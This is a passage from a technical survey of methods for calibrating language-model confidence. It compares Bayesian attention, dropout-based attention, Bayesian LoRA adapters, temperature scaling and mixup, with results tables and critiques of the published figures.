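Zhang and colleagues published the main test of BABN on unfamiliar text in 2021, along with the method itself. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on SNLI, QQP and SWAG, once with BAM and once with BABN, then measured accuracy and ECE on those datasets and the three out-of-domain ones. They took the figures for the standard models from Desai and Durrett rather than fine-tuning those models again.

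Accuracy, in per cent:

| Test set | BERT, standard | BERT, BAM | BERT, BABN | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, BAM | RoBERTa, BABN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.04 | 90.25 | 90.63 | 91.23 | 91.29 | 91.70 |
| QQP | 90.27 | 90.77 | 90.84 | 91.11 | 91.24 | 91.72 |
| SWAG | 79.40 | 79.44 | 79.57 | 82.45 | 82.61 | 83.12 |
| MNLI | 73.52 | 73.81 | 74.32 | 78.79 | 79.11 | 79.86 |
| TwitterPPDB | 87.63 | 87.14 | 88.32 | 86.72 | 86.87 | 87.31 |
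| HellaSWAG | 34.48 | 35.18 | 36.23 | 41.68 | 42.04 | 43.11 |

ECE, in percentage points:

| Test set | BERT, standard | BERT, BAM | BERT, BABN | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, BAM | RoBERTa, BABN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 2.85 | 2.62 |
| QQP | 2.71 | 2.91 | 1.42 | 2.33 | 2.01 | 1.74 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 2.38 | 1.91 | 1.76 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| MNLI | 7.03 | 6.40 | 5.09 | 3.62 | 2.94 | 2.67 |
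| TwitterPPDB | 8.51 | 9.21 | 7.43 | 9.55 | 9.50 | 9.42 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 12.49 | 11.82 | 11.93 | 11.21 | 9.72 |

BABN has the highest accuracy in every row, for both models. Its gains over standard attention average 0.5 points in-domain and 1.1 points out-of-domain. ECE fell in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception is RoBERTa on SNLI, where it rose from 1.93 to 2.62.

Outside the training domain, Bayesian attention belief networks lowered the average ECE from 8.9 to 7.7. The largest improvements, about two points each, were for RoBERTa on HellaSWAG and BERT on MNLI. RoBERTa's ECE on TwitterPPDB barely changed. BAM lowered the average only to 8.6, and it made BERT both less accurate and worse calibrated on TwitterPPDB.

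### Higher accuracy at about the same confidence

ECE can fall because a model becomes less confident or because it becomes more accurate. If all of a model's calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That assumption is reasonable for the out-of-domain sets, because the temperatures Desai and Durrett found to suit them were all above 1, so the standard models needed lower confidence.

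On this assumption, RoBERTa's average confidence on MNLI was 82.4% with standard attention and 82.5% with BABN, so the whole improvement in ECE came from additional correct answers. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's confidence fell by 0.8 points and BERT's rose by about one point. Across the six out-of-domain results, average confidence fell by 0.1 points while accuracy rose by 1.1.

BABN did little to lower the models' confidence on unfamiliar text. RoBERTa with BABN classified 87% of the TwitterPPDB pairs correctly, with an average confidence of about 97%. A likely reason is that BABN uses expected attention weights at test time, so the model's confidence doesn't reflect how much its predictions would vary between random draws of those weights.

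### Which changes exceed the noise

Zhang and colleagues do not report standard deviations for this experiment or the number of runs behind each figure. The best available guide to chance variation is the spread of the baseline runs that Park and Caragea report. If the BABN figures are also averages of five runs with the same spread, chance alone would produce a difference of more than about 1.75 standard deviations in one comparison out of 20. The table compares each change in ECE with that threshold.

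| Test set | BERT, change | BERT, threshold | RoBERTa, change | RoBERTa, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.56 | 1.4 | +0.69 | 0.9 |
| QQP | −1.29 | 0.9 | −0.59 | 0.2 |
| SWAG | −0.58 | 3.2 | −0.44 | 1.8 |
| MNLI | −1.94 | 3.7 | −0.95 | 5.6 |
| TwitterPPDB | −1.08 | 1.1 | −0.13 | 1.1 |
| HellaSWAG | −0.80 | 4.9 | −2.21 | 5.6 |

Only the two improvements on QQP, which is in-domain, clearly exceed the noise. Of the six out-of-domain improvements, BERT's on TwitterPPDB is right at the noise threshold and the other five are well below it. The test could not have detected any improvement for RoBERTa on MNLI. Its baseline ECE was only 3.62, so even a fall to zero would have been below the threshold.

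The accuracy gains are clearer, since four of the six out-of-domain gains exceed the threshold: BERT's on MNLI and HellaSWAG, and RoBERTa's on MNLI and TwitterPPDB.

The conclusion for RoBERTa changes if we estimate noise from the smaller spread that He and colleagues measured in their own baseline runs. The decreases in ECE on MNLI and HellaSWAG and the increase on SNLI then exceed the noise, but the change on TwitterPPDB still does not.

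ECE also fell in all six out-of-domain results, although each comes from a separately fine-tuned model. If BABN had no effect and each ECE were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would fall only once in 64 times. The average improvement of 1.2 points is therefore probably more than luck, but it could still come from another difference between the 2020 and 2021 experiments, such as the software or the tuning.

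### The missing baseline

A fair comparison would run standard attention and BABN with the same code and settings, because differences in either can affect accuracy. When He and colleagues reran standard RoBERTa, its accuracy rose by 0.15 to 1.53 points on five of the six datasets. On MNLI it reached 79.87%, compared with 79.86% for BABN.

They copied BABN's published figures rather than rerunning it, and concluded that it has "a limited effect on the OD [out-of-domain] calibration". No one appears to have published an independent rerun of BABN on these datasets.

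*Alignment Attention by Matching Key and Query Distributions* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a second paper from the group that developed BABN, raises further doubt about the role of randomness. Zhang, Fan and colleagues kept the attention weights non-random and added a penalty to the training loss that grows when the queries and keys within a head have different distributions. They tested two versions of the penalty on the same six datasets, against the same copied baselines. The next table shows RoBERTa's accuracy and ECE with the version that had the lower ECE on all three out-of-domain sets.

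| Test set | Standard attention, rerun by He and colleagues | BABN | Alignment attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.89 / 2.21 | 91.70 / 2.62 | 91.68 / 2.52 |
| QQP | 91.26 / 2.44 | 91.72 / 1.74 | 91.53 / 1.89 |
| SWAG | 83.98 / 1.38 | 83.12 / 1.32 | 83.14 / 1.43 |
| MNLI | 79.87 / 4.06 | 79.86 / 2.67 | 79.60 / 2.79 |
| TwitterPPDB | 86.15 / 10.09 | 87.31 / 9.42 | 87.33 / 9.40 |
| HellaSWAG | 42.99 / 8.80 | 43.11 / 9.72 | 42.88 / 9.77 |

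Alignment attention and BABN have almost the same results. With BERT included, ten of the twelve ECE values differ by 0.15 points or less between the two methods. The largest difference is for BERT on MNLI, where BABN has an ECE of 5.09 and alignment attention has 5.65.

One explanation is that many mild constraints on attention help about equally, in which case the random weights and the Bayesian theory are not essential. Another is that the group's training setup differed from Desai and Durrett's and would have improved standard attention too. The SNLI results fit the second explanation, because BAM, BABN and both versions of alignment attention all gave RoBERTa an ECE between 2.5 and 2.9, above the copied baseline of 1.93. Standard attention might have had an ECE in the same range if the group had run it.

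The best-supported calibration gain is RoBERTa's on MNLI, because BABN's ECE of 2.67 is lower than both published baselines, 3.62 and 4.06. But this result also depends on which items are tested. Standard RoBERTa had an ECE of 1.41 on the half of the MNLI data that Desai and Durrett kept for development. If Zhang and colleagues had made a new split, the different test items alone could explain the gain. They probably reused the published halves, since their HellaSWAG accuracies are close to those on the harder published half and far from RoBERTa's 59% on the easier one.

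On HellaSWAG, the rerun of standard attention had a lower ECE than BABN, 8.80 compared with 9.72, so the improvement from 11.93 is doubtful.

### Accuracy on other language tasks and under attack

The evidence that BABN raises accuracy is stronger within the training domain than outside it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT-base on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and averaged five runs. BABN raised the score on all eight tasks, by 0.4 to 2.7 points. Each gain is at least three times the standard deviation of the BABN runs, although the baseline has no published standard deviation. BAM raised seven of the eight scores, and its average gain was about half of BABN's.

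BABN also scored 0.3 to 0.9 points higher than the better version of alignment attention on six of the GLUE tasks. This is some evidence that random attention itself helps, but these tests did not measure confidence, and the test data came from the same sources as the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three programs that try to change a model's answer by altering the text slightly, for example by replacing words with synonyms or misspelling them. They launched 1,000 attacks on each model. The table shows the percentage that failed, averaged over five datasets.

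| Attack program | Standard attention | BAM | BABN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 11.5 | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| TextBugger | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.0 |
| BAE | 29.6 | 31.0 | 32.4 |

The published average for BAM under TextFooler is 12.5, but the five figures it summarizes average 13.7. Much of BABN's advantage comes from one film review dataset, where the share of TextBugger attacks that failed rose from 40.1% to 55.5%. On another dataset, BAE attacks succeeded more often against BABN than against standard attention.

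A model that resists small changes in wording may also perform better on unfamiliar text. But the test measures only whether answers change, so a model could resist every attack and still be far too confident in its mistakes.

### Twenty sampled attention maps

Only the experiment on questions about images used random attention at test time. Zhang and colleagues drew 20 sets of attention weights for each question and evaluated the resulting probabilities with a measure called Patch Accuracy vs Patch Uncertainty (PAvPU). Fan and colleagues describe how it works. For each question, a statistical test compares the sampled probabilities of the two leading answers. If the difference is significant at the 5% level, the model counts as certain. The score is the share of cases in which the model is right and certain or wrong and uncertain:

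$$\text{PAvPU} = \frac{n_{\text{right, certain}} + n_{\text{wrong, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

| Measure | Standard attention | BAM | BABN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original images | 66.74 | 66.82 | 66.92 |
| PAvPU, original images | 71.96 | 72.01 | 72.21 |
| Accuracy, noisy images | 63.58 | 63.98 | 64.40 |
| PAvPU, noisy images | 68.29 | 68.58 | 70.43 |

PAvPU does not measure calibration. If the leading answer has a probability of about 60% in every draw and the next has 30%, the model counts as certain, just as it would if the leading answer had 99%. Whether the model counts as certain also depends on the number of draws, since a larger sample makes smaller differences statistically significant.

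A model that was certain of every answer would have a PAvPU equal to its accuracy, so the useful measure is how far PAvPU exceeds accuracy. On the original images, this margin was almost the same with standard attention (5.2 points) and BABN (5.3). On images with added noise, it was 4.7 points with standard attention and 6.0 with BABN. This suggests that sampled attention helps to flag mistakes when the input is degraded, and it is the closest the experiments come to showing a benefit from random attention at test time.

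Even this benefit may depend on details of the setup. BAM raised PAvPU on the original images by 1.2 points in the 2020 experiments of Fan and colleagues, which used a six-layer model, but by 0.05 points in the four-layer model of 2021.

The only test of BABN's upward path also used these image questions, so it did not measure how the path affects calibration on text. With $\sigma$ at zero, BABN's PAvPU on the original images was 69.99, lower than standard attention's, so its advantage there depends on setting $\sigma$ to one millionth.

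### Cost and simpler alternatives

BABN adds computation mainly during training. In a translation model that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch, the time per step rose from 0.08 to 0.11 seconds, a smaller percentage increase than the 58% for ALBERT. Predicting with expected weights takes about as much computation as standard attention, but drawing 20 attention maps requires running the attention layers 20 times for each input.

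Temperature scaling takes far less computation than BABN, and Desai and Durrett completed all their temperature searches in less than 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. With temperatures fitted in-domain, both models had a lower ECE than with BABN on all three in-domain sets and on MNLI and TwitterPPDB. BABN gave a lower ECE only on HellaSWAG. Label smoothing gave a lower ECE than BABN in five of the six out-of-domain cases, including 2.14 against 9.72 for RoBERTa on HellaSWAG, but it made in-domain calibration much worse.

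BABN's advantage over temperature scaling and label smoothing is in accuracy. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, and label smoothing often lowers it. A developer could also apply temperature scaling to a model trained with BABN, but Zhang and colleagues do not report results for that combination.

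## Later Bayesian methods: sampled attention at test time and Bayesian adapters

A BABN needs its own fine-tuning procedure, but the usual shortcut at test time removes almost all the randomness this procedure introduces. Later methods avoid the procedure in two ways. Some take an ordinary fine-tuned model and make its attention vary randomly only during prediction. Others fine-tune a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and estimate a probability distribution over those weights.

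### Attention scores that depend on dropout

*UAT-LITE* builds on dropout sampling, which keeps dropout on at test time, runs the model several times and averages the results. It also uses the variation between runs to change the attention scores.

The measurement takes place at the embedding, the list of $d$ numbers that represents a token before the first layer. In each of $M$ passes, usually ten, dropout sets a different random tenth of these numbers to zero. The program computes the standard deviation of each number over the passes and averages the results to get the token's uncertainty:

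$$U(x_j) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \text{Std}_{m}\bigl(z_{j,k}^{(m)}\bigr)$$

where $z_{j,k}^{(m)}$ is the $k$-th number for token $j$ in pass $m$. It then shrinks each attention score before the softmax:

$$\tilde\Phi_{ij} = \Phi_{ij}\, e^{-\lambda u_{ij}}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ is 0.5, and $u_{ij}$ is by default the uncertainty of the query token. The first pass uses an uncertainty of zero, and each later pass uses the estimate from the passes before it. The program then averages the logits from all passes and converts the average to probabilities.

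If the query token has an uncertainty of 0.2, the factor is 0.905, and the attention weights for the earlier scores of 1, 0 and −1 change from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% to 63.8%, 25.8% and 10.4%. An uncertain token therefore spreads its own attention more evenly. The stated aim is slightly different, namely to reduce the influence of uncertain tokens on the rest of the text. An alternative version uses the key token's uncertainty instead, but it achieves this aim only when the score is positive. Multiplying a score of −1 by 0.905 moves it closer to zero, which gives the uncertain token more attention.

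It is also doubtful that $U$ measures what the model does not know. Dropout at a rate of 10% gives a number $z$ a standard deviation of $|z|/3$, regardless of what the model has learned. Over many passes, $U$ should therefore settle at a third of the average absolute value in the embedding. Multiplying all embeddings by a constant should leave the ranking of tokens by $U$ unchanged, but in the paper's tests the old and new rankings had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.23. With ten passes, many of the differences between tokens may be due to chance. $U$ did have a rank correlation of 0.37 with the uncertainty of the model's predictions on MNLI, but the correlation was about zero on a second dataset.

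Averaging logits instead of probabilities also weakens the effect of disagreement between draws. In the earlier example, the probabilities from the 20 draws average 72.5%, but averaging the logits gives 84% if there are only two possible answers.

### Dropout sampling did better without the attention step

The main tests use BERT-base on three tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), natural language inference (MNLI), and deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2). The table gives ECE in percentage points, computed with 15 bins.

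| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 18.68 | 8.16 | 5.31 | 10.72 |
| UAT-LITE | 16.47 | 6.38 | 6.08 | 9.64 |
| Dropout sampling, ten passes | 16.00 | 5.65 | 5.01 | 8.89 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.88 | 1.48 | 1.63 | 3.66 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 7.60 | 2.01 | 1.91 | 3.84 |

UAT-LITE lowers the average ECE by about one point. Plain dropout sampling has a lower ECE than UAT-LITE on all three tasks, and temperature scaling reduces ECE by about two thirds with almost no extra computation.

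The best evidence for the attention step is a control experiment that used the same dropout rates as UAT-LITE but left attention unchanged. Its average ECE was 11.6. However, the paper's three versions of dropout sampling have average ECEs from 8.9 to 11.6. This range is wider than UAT-LITE's whole improvement, so details of the dropout setup could matter more than the change to attention.

The abstract reports an average ECE reduction of about 20%, but the table's figures give 10%. Averaging the percentage changes on the three tasks gives only 6%, because ECE rose by 15% on SST-2. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Its closest figures are a 22% reduction on MNLI alone and a 21.1% reduction in a SQuAD test that isolated the attention step. An appendix mentions "the main revision tables", so the main results may have changed during revision while the abstract kept an older figure.

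MNLI also tests models on new genres through its "mismatched" test items, while its "matched" items come from the same genres as the training data.

| Method | Matched accuracy | Matched ECE | Mismatched accuracy | Mismatched ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 71.62 | 8.09 | 74.59 | 5.55 |
| UAT-LITE | 70.99 | 6.50 | 73.95 | 4.02 |
| Dropout sampling | 70.90 | 5.86 | 73.98 | 3.34 |
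| Temperature scaling | 71.62 | 1.47 | 74.59 | 2.08 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 71.05 | 1.63 | 73.94 | 1.99 |

This is a weak test of unfamiliar text, since the standard model is more accurate and better calibrated on the new genres. The model also seems undertrained. Desai and Durrett's BERT reached 73.52% on MNLI after training only on SNLI, whereas this one reached 71.62% on the matched items after training on MNLI itself.

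UAT-LITE looks best on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shared words suggest the wrong answer. ECE fell from 30.9 to 24.0 with UAT-LITE, to 22.8 with temperature scaling, and to 19.1 with both. However, accuracy on HANS was about 48% with two possible answers, so almost anything that lowers confidence would improve ECE. On three other out-of-domain sets, the combination was slightly worse than temperature scaling alone.

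For a user deciding which answers to check, a more relevant measure is the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs. With UAT-LITE, this rate rose from 14.5% to 14.8% on MNLI and from 52.9% to 53.9% on HANS, so the model did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better, even though its ECE fell.

UAT-LITE is also 22.7 times slower, taking 1,427 milliseconds instead of 63 to process a batch of 32 texts. The ten passes account for only a factor of ten. The gains also don't carry over reliably to other models. On MNLI, RoBERTa's ECE fell only from 4.0 to 3.9, and the ECE of BERT-large (335 million parameters) rose from 15.2 to 17.2.

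### Drawing tokens at random

*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2026) proposes a simpler way to randomise a trained model's attention. The method treats the softmax weights for each query as probabilities, draws $\nu$ tokens with replacement, and uses each token's share of the draws as its new weight. For example, if three tokens have softmax weights of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, ten draws might select them seven, two and one times, giving new weights of 70%, 20% and 10%.

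Each random weight has mean $W$, its softmax weight, and variance $W(1-W)/\nu$. The first weight in the example has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points at $\nu = 10$ and 1.5 points at $\nu = 1{,}000$. The noise depends on the scores only through the softmax weights, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. In a BABN, the same addition can remove most of the noise.

To choose $\nu$, Yadav and colleagues minimise

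$$\mathcal{L}(\nu) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\lVert f_\nu(x) - f(x)\rVert - \lVert y - f(x)\rVert\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

on held-out data. Here $f(x)$ is the ordinary prediction, $f_\nu(x)$ is the prediction from one random pass and $y$ is the true value. The first distance is how far the noise moves the prediction, and the second is how far the ordinary prediction was from the truth. The best $\nu$ makes the two distances as similar as possible, so a model with larger errors gets more noise.

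Yadav and colleagues tested the method on global weather forecasts, time-series forecasts and eight regression tasks. They report that, before any further adjustment, it was the best calibrated of the methods they compared, and that it needed almost a thousand times less computation to adapt than the next-best method. They did not test it on language, and a text classifier would probably need a different objective, since this one compares numerical predictions with numerical outcomes. Because $\nu$ comes from held-out data, it may be wrong for a new domain, as a temperature can be. Yadav and colleagues call the method "a probabilistic method but not a Bayesian one" because it has no prior over the model's parameters.

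### Distributions over adapter weights

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a large weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ can have 4,096 rows and eight columns, and $A$ the reverse. Fine-tuning then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which makes it practical to estimate a distribution over them. Given such a distribution, the prediction is an average over $N$ sampled adapters:

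$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, W_0, A_n, B_n).$$

The samples are different adapters that the model could have learned from the same training data. If several adapters fit the Quora questions equally well but disagree about a tweet, averaging their predictions lowers the confidence on the tweet and leaves it high on the Quora questions. Sampled attention cannot do this because it has only one set of learned parameters.

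Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, describe the main ways to estimate the distribution. Laplace-LoRA (2024) starts from an ordinary trained adapter and places a normal distribution around it, with covariance

$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in the adapter weights in each direction. $I$ is the identity matrix, and here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. The distribution is narrower in directions where a small change would alter the predictions on the training data more. Laplace-LoRA then treats the logits as a linear function of the adapter weights, so it can sample logits directly without running the model again.

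BLoB (2024) learns the distribution during fine-tuning. Each entry of $A$ has a learned mean and a learned spread, and the program draws

$$W = W_0 + B(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is normally distributed noise and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. As in a BABN, the objective is an evidence lower bound, but the random quantities are adapter weights.

ScalaBL (2025) reduces the number of learned spreads by inserting a random vector $s$ between the two matrices, so that $W = W_0 + B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A$. When $B$ has eight columns, ScalaBL needs eight spreads per adapted matrix, whereas BLoB needs 32,768 for the matrix in the example.

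*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both $A$ and $B$ random. For each, it draws a small matrix, typically nine by nine, and passes it through a learned transformation that allows distributions other than the normal. It then uses further learned matrices to expand the result to full size, and adds a little more noise. This increases the number of trainable parameters from 4.48 million to 4.9 million and training time by 23%. With four samples, a prediction takes 2.8 times as long as with an ordinary adapter.

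### Out-of-domain results on a seven-billion-parameter model

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice elementary science questions. They tested it on two other sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and on four subject areas from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark: computer science, engineering, law and health. The table gives accuracy and then ECE, averaged over the datasets in each group. Each figure comes from three runs.

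| Method | OpenBookQA (in-domain) | ARC (2 sets) | MMLU (4 areas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 77.7 / 9.8 | 72.8 / 19.0 | 42.2 / 35.5 |
| Dropout sampling | 77.7 / 8.8 | 72.5 / 18.5 | 41.9 / 35.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 77.7 / 7.2 | 72.4 / 7.9 | 43.3 / 18.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 78.1 / 3.5 | 73.9 / 4.3 | 42.7 / 17.2 |
| BLoB | 81.5 / 3.8 | 72.0 / 7.5 | 42.9 / 19.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6 / 5.7 | 74.2 / 6.7 | 43.1 / 15.2 |

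The ordinary adapter is badly overconfident on MMLU, with an average confidence of about 78% and an accuracy of 42%. The three Bayesian methods and temperature scaling each roughly halve its ECE. Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest average ECE, three points below temperature scaling, but this lead is uncertain because the ECE of temperature scaling had a standard deviation of five to six points between runs in each MMLU area.

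Temperature scaling cannot change a model's answers, but its accuracy on the engineering questions is 44.4%, compared with 41.2% for the ordinary adapter, so the rows of the table must come from separate training runs. Small differences in the table may therefore come from training rather than the calibration method. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest engineering accuracy of the six methods, 37.5%, although its average accuracy on MMLU is slightly higher than the ordinary adapter's.

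Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing at 0.1. Label smoothing alone usually lowers out-of-domain ECE, so it could explain some of Bayesian-LoRA's advantage unless the other methods in the table also used it.

The method also worked on larger models, though only in-domain. On mathematics problems, it lowered the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter model from 12.2 to 5.8 and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 9.0 to 6.3. Temperature scaling lowered them only to 10.7 and 8.9.

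### Bayesian adapters under one protocol

Samplawski and colleagues built Bayesian Adaptation Gym to compare these methods using the same code, models and data. It includes Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and ScalaBL, but not Bayesian-LoRA. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes and ran each experiment four times. For methods that require sampling, they drew ten samples per prediction. The average in-domain ECE on OpenBookQA was as follows.

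| Model size (billions of parameters) | Ordinary adapter | Dropout sampling | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20.9 | 19.7 | 5.6 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 1.7 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Temperature scaling comes within 1.3 points of the best Bayesian method at every model size. The ordinary adapter also becomes better calibrated as the model grows, which leaves less to correct. Laplace-LoRA's results are erratic, and at 14 billion parameters they are far worse than with no correction.

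The comparison is just as close out of domain. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, ECE averaged over five MMLU subjects was 30.6 with the ordinary adapter, 14.2 with temperature scaling, 13.7 with BLoB and 14.8 with ScalaBL. Laplace-LoRA reduced it only to 22.2, and dropout sampling to 29.4. Accuracy was 39.8% with the ordinary adapter and about 41% with BLoB and ScalaBL.

Bayesian adapters had a clearer advantage on Winogrande, where the model decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The table gives the ECE of the eight-billion-parameter model after training on different amounts of data.

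| Training examples | Ordinary adapter | Temperature scaling | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 26.4 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| 2,558 | 17.0 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| 10,234 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

With 2,558 examples, ScalaBL's ECE was less than half that of temperature scaling, even though temperature scaling used 30,164 additional labelled examples to choose its temperature. ScalaBL's accuracy was about one point lower than the ordinary adapter's with 2,558 examples, and more than three points lower with 10,234.

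Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier would probably do better to collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because four of the benchmark's five authors also developed ScalaBL. They see more promise for Bayesian adapters where labelled data are scarce and the base model knows little about the subject. When they used the adapters to choose which examples a person should label next, every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA gave better probabilities than the ordinary adapter.

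### Attention or parameters

These results give little reason to model uncertainty in attention rather than elsewhere in the network. The strongest evidence against doing so is that ordinary dropout sampling calibrated BERT better than UAT-LITE did on all three tasks. The adapter methods mostly produced larger improvements, but they used different models and tasks, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. In the small transformers that Cinquin and colleagues trained from scratch, however, random attention gave better calibration than random parameters on one of two tasks.

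Sampled attention and Bayesian adapters also overlap. Samplawski and colleagues attach their adapters to the query and value matrices, while Lin and colleagues attach theirs to the query and key matrices. Both also adapt the output layer. A random change to the query matrix makes the attention weights random too, but this randomness reflects uncertainty about what the model learned.

Making only the output layer uncertain may not be enough for good calibration. Lin and colleagues include a version of Laplace-LoRA that does this. Its ECE was 5.4 on OpenBookQA but averaged 34.3 on MMLU, almost as high as the ordinary adapter's. The MMLU result is puzzling because this version's cross-entropy loss was about as low as that of the full version, which had half the ECE.

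How a method sets the amount of randomness may matter more than where it adds the randomness. Dropout sampling also varies the adapter, but at a fixed rate, and it barely lowered out-of-domain ECE in either set of adapter experiments. BLoB and ScalaBL learn the amount from the training data and did much better. But scaling by a single temperature often matched them on unfamiliar subjects. Much of the error they corrected there was therefore probably general overconfidence, which a method can reduce without identifying which words or questions the model is uncertain about.

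## How mixup works and why it changes a model's confidence

Developers can also reduce general overconfidence by changing the training data, without using random weights. Ordinary fine-tuning sets a target of 100% for the correct answer to every example. Mixup replaces the examples with blends of two and divides the target between their answers in the same proportions as the blend.

### Blending two examples

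*mixup* (2017) introduced the method, mainly for image classifiers. The training program takes two examples with inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and computes

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Each label $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for every other answer. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, mixup overlays a photograph of a cat and one of a dog and sets the target to 70% cat and 30% dog. The program usually pairs each example with a random partner from the same batch, then trains on the blends with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

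The weight comes from a symmetric Beta distribution, whose density is

$$p(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}}{B(\alpha,\alpha)}.$$

The constant $B(\alpha,\alpha)$ makes the total probability 1. The developer chooses $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely. Smaller values of $\alpha$ push $\lambda$ towards 0 or 1, so most blends closely resemble one real example, and larger values push it towards one half. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the larger of the two weights averages 0.84. It exceeds 0.95 in about 36% of blends and is below 0.6 in about 11%.

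The average target for the leading answer is higher than 84%, because some examples are mixed with a partner that has the same label. With three balanced classes, this happens one time in three, and the target then stays at 100%. The average is therefore 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 84%, or about 89%.

| $\alpha$ | Average larger weight | Average top target, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |
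| 0.4 | 84% | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, the average is close to the 90% target of label smoothing at 0.1. But label smoothing softens every target equally, while mixup softens each target by an amount that depends on how far it moves the input towards another example.

### Where to blend a text

Mixup can blend two images by averaging their pixels, but it can't blend two words by averaging their token numbers, because a language model's vocabulary assigns those numbers arbitrarily. The average of tokens 2,000 and 4,000 is token 3,000, which could be any unrelated word. Mixup must instead blend text after the model has turned the tokens into lists of numbers that have meaningful averages. In *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration*, Zhang and Vaidya (2021) compared three places to do this in BERT-base.

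The earliest layer where mixup can blend two texts is the embedding layer. The program blends the first token of one text with the first token of the other, then the second with the second, and so on. No real text could produce the resulting sequence, since one position might hold 60% of "film" and 40% of "not". If one text is shorter, the program fills it up with separator tokens. With 64 training sentences from film reviews, accuracy was 82.0% when the program padded each text only to the length of its partner, and 69.2% when it padded every text to the length of the longest.

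In manifold mixup, the first $k$ layers process the two texts separately, the program averages their hidden representations position by position, and the remaining layers process the blend. For each batch, the program picks $k$ at random from a set of permitted layers.

The latest place to mix two examples is the sentence vector, the list of numbers that BERT's output layer uses to classify the text. This vector comes from the final representation of a special token at the start of the text. When mixing happens here, the earlier layers process real text and only the output layer receives blends. Mixing embeddings and mixing sentence vectors are the two extreme cases of manifold mixup.

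### From blended targets to confidence on real text

The average target of 89% applies only to blends. In principle, a model could learn to recognise how blended an input is and give 100% confidence to real, unblended text. How far confidence falls on real text therefore depends on how the model generalises from the blends.

The effect is easiest to calculate when mixup blends sentence vectors, because the output layer is linear and the logits of a blend are therefore the weighted average of the two texts' logits. Suppose there are two balanced classes and the correct class's logit exceeds the other by the same gap $d$ for every text. A blend of two texts with different labels then has a gap of $(2\lambda-1)d$ and a target of $\lambda$. No single $d$ fits every blend, since a weight of 0.6 requires $d$ to be about 2.0 and a weight of 0.95 requires about 3.3. Over all pairs, including those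 with the same label, the loss at $\alpha = 0.4$ is lowest when $d$ is about 3.8, whereas ordinary training sets no limit on $d$. At 3.8, the confidence on real texts is about 98%, well above the average target of 92% for two classes.

No such formula exists for blends at earlier layers, because the layers that follow are not linear. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, offer a more general account. They split each blend into a systematic part and random noise:

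$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x} + \bar\lambda(x_i - \bar{x}) + \epsilon_i^x, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar\lambda(y_i - \bar{y}) + \epsilon_i^y.$$

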